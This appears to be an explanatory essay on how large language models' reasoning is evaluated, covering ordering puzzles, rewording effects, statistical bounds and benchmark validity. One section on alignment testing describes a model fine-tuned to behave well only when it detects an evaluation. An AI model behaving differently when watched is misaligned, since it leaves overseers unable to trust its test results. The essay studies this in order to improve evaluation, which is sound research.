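When a model fails a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it's hard to tell whether it has lost the rule or just made a mistake applying it. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) chose a simpler rule, one for putting people in order. If Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Carol, then Amy is in front of Carol. The same reasoning works for a line of any length.

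Jiang and Zhai used a program to make lines of 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 1,024 people. For each pair of neighbours, the program wrote a sentence such as "Amy is in front of Bob". It then shuffled the sentences and asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. It also wrote a second version of each problem, with the same line and question but some sentences turned round ("Bob is behind Amy"). By their standard, a competent model must answer both versions correctly at every size. They mainly tested six models that answered without a chain of thought, on 200 pairs of problems at each size.

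### Two versions of the same problem

Let R be the share of pairs where the model gets both versions right, D the share where it gets both wrong, and U the share where it gets exactly one right. These add up to 1, and a pair with one right answer counts as half right, so

mean accuracy = R + U/2

| Model and size | Both right (R) | Both wrong (D) | One right (U) | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
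| GPT-4.1, 4 people | 97.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 1,024 people | 56.8% | 10.5% | 32.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, all sizes | 54.6% | 12.6% | 32.9% | 71.0% |

On problems involving 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 was 73.1% accurate overall, but in nearly a third of pairs it solved one version and failed the other. It got 77.5% of the original problems right and 68.5% of the reworded ones. Solving one version was only weak evidence that it would solve the other, because it got both right 56.8% of the time, close to the 53% or so expected if its errors on the two versions were unrelated.

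GPT-5-mini's averages are even more misleading. Out of 1,800 pairs, the rewording turned 278 right answers into wrong ones and 314 wrong answers into right ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the model's score rose only from 70.0% on the original problems to 72.0% on the reworded ones.

Some of these changes come from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the wording. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 the same problem twice, it gave the same answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% across the two versions. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 75.1% and 67.1%, so most of its inconsistency could be randomness. Randomness presumably also explains some of GPT-4.1's 32.7%.

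Shuffling the sentences again changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 percentage points, but reversing every sentence lowered it by a further 9.1 and 11.2 points respectively.

### Left and right

The researchers also described the same lines with "left" and "right" in place of "in front of" and "behind". These are the scores on the original versions across all sizes:

| Model | Front/behind | Left/right |
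|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 64.2% |

GPT-4.1 beats Qwen3.5-27B by about 12 points with one pair of words and loses by about 15 with the other, so we can't tell from either test alone which model is better at ordering. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was right for only half of them. Given its accuracy, this implies it was right about 99% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" but only about 43% of the time when it was "no". If "yes" had been the correct answer to every question, GPT-4.1 would have appeared to have mastered the rule.

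The effect of made-up words depended heavily on the phrase around them. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% when one person was "more zorbic than" another. With the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", it scored 54.6% on the reworded problems, even though the prompt explained that the two were opposites. "More" and "less" are familiar opposites whatever adjective follows them, which may be why "zorbic" caused so little trouble. This difference fits data dependence, but the study didn't count how often these phrases appear in training text.

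A model can get a perfect score on a rule in some words while hardly being able to use it in others. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B reached 100% on the relations in its training examples but stayed at about 56% on "in front of", which the examples left out. Reinforcement learning that also left out those words raised its score on them to 81.2%. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show which is better in general.

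### Reasoning and shortcuts

GPT-5.4, a newer model, got 77.1% of the original front/behind problems right with reasoning turned off and 99.9% with high reasoning effort, across all sizes up to 1,024. With high effort, it also got 99.4% of the reworded problems right.

At 2,048 people, its high-effort scores were 94.0% on the original problems and 65.0% on the reworded ones. It got both versions right in 63% of pairs and exactly one in 33%. No answer ran out of tokens, so the token limit that complicated the Tower of Hanoi results doesn't explain this drop.

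Length may not explain the much steeper fall on the reworded problems either, because the program reworded the larger problems differently. Up to 1,024 people, it reworded a block of sentences about the back of the line. At 2,048, it reworded sentences picked at random along the whole line. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, scattering the changes this way lowered its accuracy on the smaller reworded problems from 82.6% to 74.9%. The fall to 94.0% on the original problems is a better guide to the effect of length. Finding the cause of the steeper fall would require testing the model at high effort on problems with 1,024 people and scattered changes.

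A perfect score at 1,024 people wouldn't show that a model had followed a chain of 1,023 comparisons. As Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, the question is always about the two people at the ends, and each of them appears in only one sentence. If the only sentence that mentions Heather is "Heather is in front of Charles", she must be at the front, and the model can ignore everyone else.

The sample prompt in their paper accidentally illustrates the shortcut. It contains the sentence "Mark is behind Donna", which is the wrong way round for the intended line, so the sentences don't establish whether Heather is in front of Michelle. A model using the shortcut would still answer "yes".

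An earlier version of the test had a worse flaw, because the prompt listed everyone's names in the order of the line, which revealed the answer. A version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on these problems scored at least 99% at every size up to 2,048, in both wordings. When the researchers shuffled the names, it scored 62.3% on the original wording and 66.1% on the other. Success at many sizes and in two wordings therefore doesn't establish that a model has learned the rule, because both wordings can contain the same clue. The word-overlap shortcut in sentence inference creates the same problem.

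### What 200 right answers can support

GPT-4.1 answered all 200 of the original front/behind problems with eight people correctly. That doesn't prove that it never fails on such problems, but it limits how often it is likely to fail. If its true failure rate is p and its answers are independent, the probability of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

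because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n passes and no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 200 passes, the limit is 1.5%. A model that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 200.

Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 passes in a row, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. A test with a few hundred questions can therefore show that a model is usually right, but not that it is almost never wrong.

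The bound covers only problems drawn in the same way as the test items. GPT-4.1's perfect score is evidence about other lines of eight people with the same wording, question type and settings. It is not direct evidence about lines of 1,024 people, where GPT-4.1 failed 22.5% of the original problems. Testing more problems with eight people would tighten the bound for that length, but the bound still wouldn't apply to longer lines.

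A claim about every size therefore needs a reason to think the sizes behave alike. Mohsenvand had such a reason for the three-cell multiplication model, but nobody has a comparable argument for a large model reading 1,023 sentences at once.

The size at which a model "breaks" is also less certain than a graph can suggest. One definition is the first size at which the model gives the same answer to both versions less than 85% of the time. Jiang and Zhai calculated that, under this definition, a new sample of 200 pairs per size would give GPT-5 the same breaking point only half the time, because its results stay close to 85% around that size. They therefore report the whole curve instead of a single limit.

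### Predicting one test from another

Scores on whole benchmarks predict each other well, even though a score on one kind of problem poorly predicts the score on a slightly different kind. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as science, coding and professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

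Zhu used factor analysis to look for a few hidden scores, called factors, that could account for the correlations. With three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. But its data came from the same leaderboard, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

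Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of paid professional work or multi-step tool use, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors raised this to 81%, though the gain depended on the statistical method. Prediction was easier because the other 11 benchmarks included the rest of the professional ones.

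The scores could rise together without a single ability behind them all. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two unrelated abilities would rise together if companies improved both each year. The largest factor followed release date fairly closely. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the real change could have been zero or more than 30 percentage points.

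Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that models are becoming more specialised. In scores on four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, whose scores can always be described perfectly with three components. The largest would therefore explain a big share by chance, so we can't conclude much from the fall.

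The number of factors also depends on the method researchers use to choose it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits what earlier studies called "language understanding" or "reasoning" into several skills, such as understanding long documents, that behave differently across models. One broad factor and several narrower skills can both reasonably describe the same scores.

We can't tell from these correlations which problems a particular model will get wrong. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) extends the test of changed names and numbers to other languages. It left out one language at a time and predicted the scores in that language from the model's size and the language's features. Its predictions were within about 3 points for the average score in a language and about 6 points for an individual model's score. But Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where its predicted score was 75%.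 The features of the languages explained 92% of the differences between languages but only 23% of the cases where a model did unusually well or badly in a particular language.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or attention to detail, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale. They then tested 15 models and gave each an ability level on every scale. An ability of 4 in logical reasoning means the model has about a 50% chance of success on questions that demand level 4.

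These profiles help explain why a model can seem good at reasoning on one benchmark and bad at it on another. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had ability levels of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on the school maths test GSM8K, where a typical question requires levels of 0 to 2, but only 13.3% on the harder part of an olympiad maths benchmark, where some required levels reach 4 or 5.

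Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program on each model's past results to predict, from a question's ratings alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out.

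This is some of the best evidence that results on one set of questions can help predict results on another. But a score of 0.75 means that the program ranks a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round. Profiles can also predict which kinds of question are hard for a model, but they may not predict which wording will cause errors. The program would presumably miss the inconsistency in the ordering test, for example, because the two versions of a problem demand almost the same abilities and so should get almost the same ratings.

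Predictions are also less reliable for tasks harder than the ones used to build the profiles. Zhou and colleagues had very few questions at level 5 or above. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a similar collection in which no question reached level 5 on any scale and only a small proportion reached level 4.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

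A benchmark can predict results on other benchmarks without measuring the ability it is named after. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

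The choice of questions was another common weakness. Researchers built 27.0% of the benchmarks at least partly from questions that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of an American maths contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so scores don't predict how models will do with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, although contamination has probably raised scores on it. They are more doubtful about using it as evidence of logical reasoning in general, because its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

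Zhou and colleagues used their scales to check 20 benchmarks for this problem. They looked for benchmarks whose questions cover a wide range of difficulty in the abilities they are meant to measure and require little of any other ability. None met both conditions. One medical calculation benchmark, for example, mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in the information it received. The researchers chose the pass marks themselves, and a few benchmarks might have passed with slightly different ones. But the mixture of demands is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a score to measure a single ability.

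### Finite tests and alignment

Researchers also use behavioural tests to judge alignment, which is roughly whether a model's aims and conduct fit what people intend. They might check whether the model refuses dangerous requests or follows instructions when it could gain by cheating. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite set of such tests can establish that a model is aligned if the model can detect signs that it is being tested.

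The argument starts from two possible explanations of a model's behaviour, θ and θ′. Under θ, the model behaves well everywhere. Under θ′, it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test and badly otherwise. A test can separate the two only if they would produce different results. If

P(results | θ) = P(results | θ′)

for every possible set of results, no analysis of those results can tell which explanation is true. Good behaviour then narrows the possibilities to a group that includes both.

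Test prompts may have a style that the model saw during training, and the model may have learned to be careful only in response to that style. It could do this without recognising tests perfectly or intending to deceive anyone. We can't tell from the results alone whether this is happening or the model is following a deliberate strategy.

To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to follow the rules when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when it saw those signals but behaved differently when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because Santos-Grueiro trained it to do this, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary models behave this way.

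Much of the argument would apply to arithmetic too, since no list of right sums rules out a wrong one. But a researcher can draw sums at random from the range that matters and use the 3/n bound to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. That works because a sum in a test looks the same as a sum anywhere else. If a model can tell tests from real use, even a thousand good results on randomly chosen tests may be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

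According to Santos-Grueiro, such tests can still find real failures and put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves under the tested conditions. More realistic tests also help, since a model can't treat a test differently if it can't recognise it. But a perfect score on an obvious safety test is weak evidence about what the model does elsewhere, so Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the model.

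### Open mathematical problems

The failures on ordering and multiplication seem odd given what leading models did in mathematics in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

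On the same day, OpenAI also published an AI-generated method for multiplying whole numbers. As Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the method needs very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. Many mathematicians had believed that n log n was the best possible, according to David Harvey's note on the algorithm.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because they come from a later model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did badly on long lines of people when they had to answer without reasoning, and GPT-3 failed at multiplication several years earlier. Those failures don't show what the strongest models can do now. A single model could also discover a fast way to multiply and still make mistakes when multiplying long numbers without writing anything down, much as Claude could write a program for Tower of Hanoi but not list the moves.

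The proofs are very strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat stored answers or can't sustain long chains of reasoning. The answer to an open problem isn't in the training text, and a correct proof remains correct however the model found it. One such proof is enough to show that the model can sometimes do this kind of work.

In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model received about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, and made progress on about 9% of them. That is an extraordinary result for open problems, but we can't use it to predict whether the model will solve the next one, or whether it will correctly answer 1,000 simple questions in a row.

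Success on hard problems is also consistent with data dependence. A model can produce a new proof by combining methods it learned from thousands of papers, and it may do so more often in fields where its training data included more papers. Researchers could test this by comparing the problems it solved with the roughly 3,600 on which OpenAI reported no progress, counting how much work related to each problem had appeared before the model's training ended. They would also have to match the problems for difficulty, which is much harder for open problems than for sums because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is.
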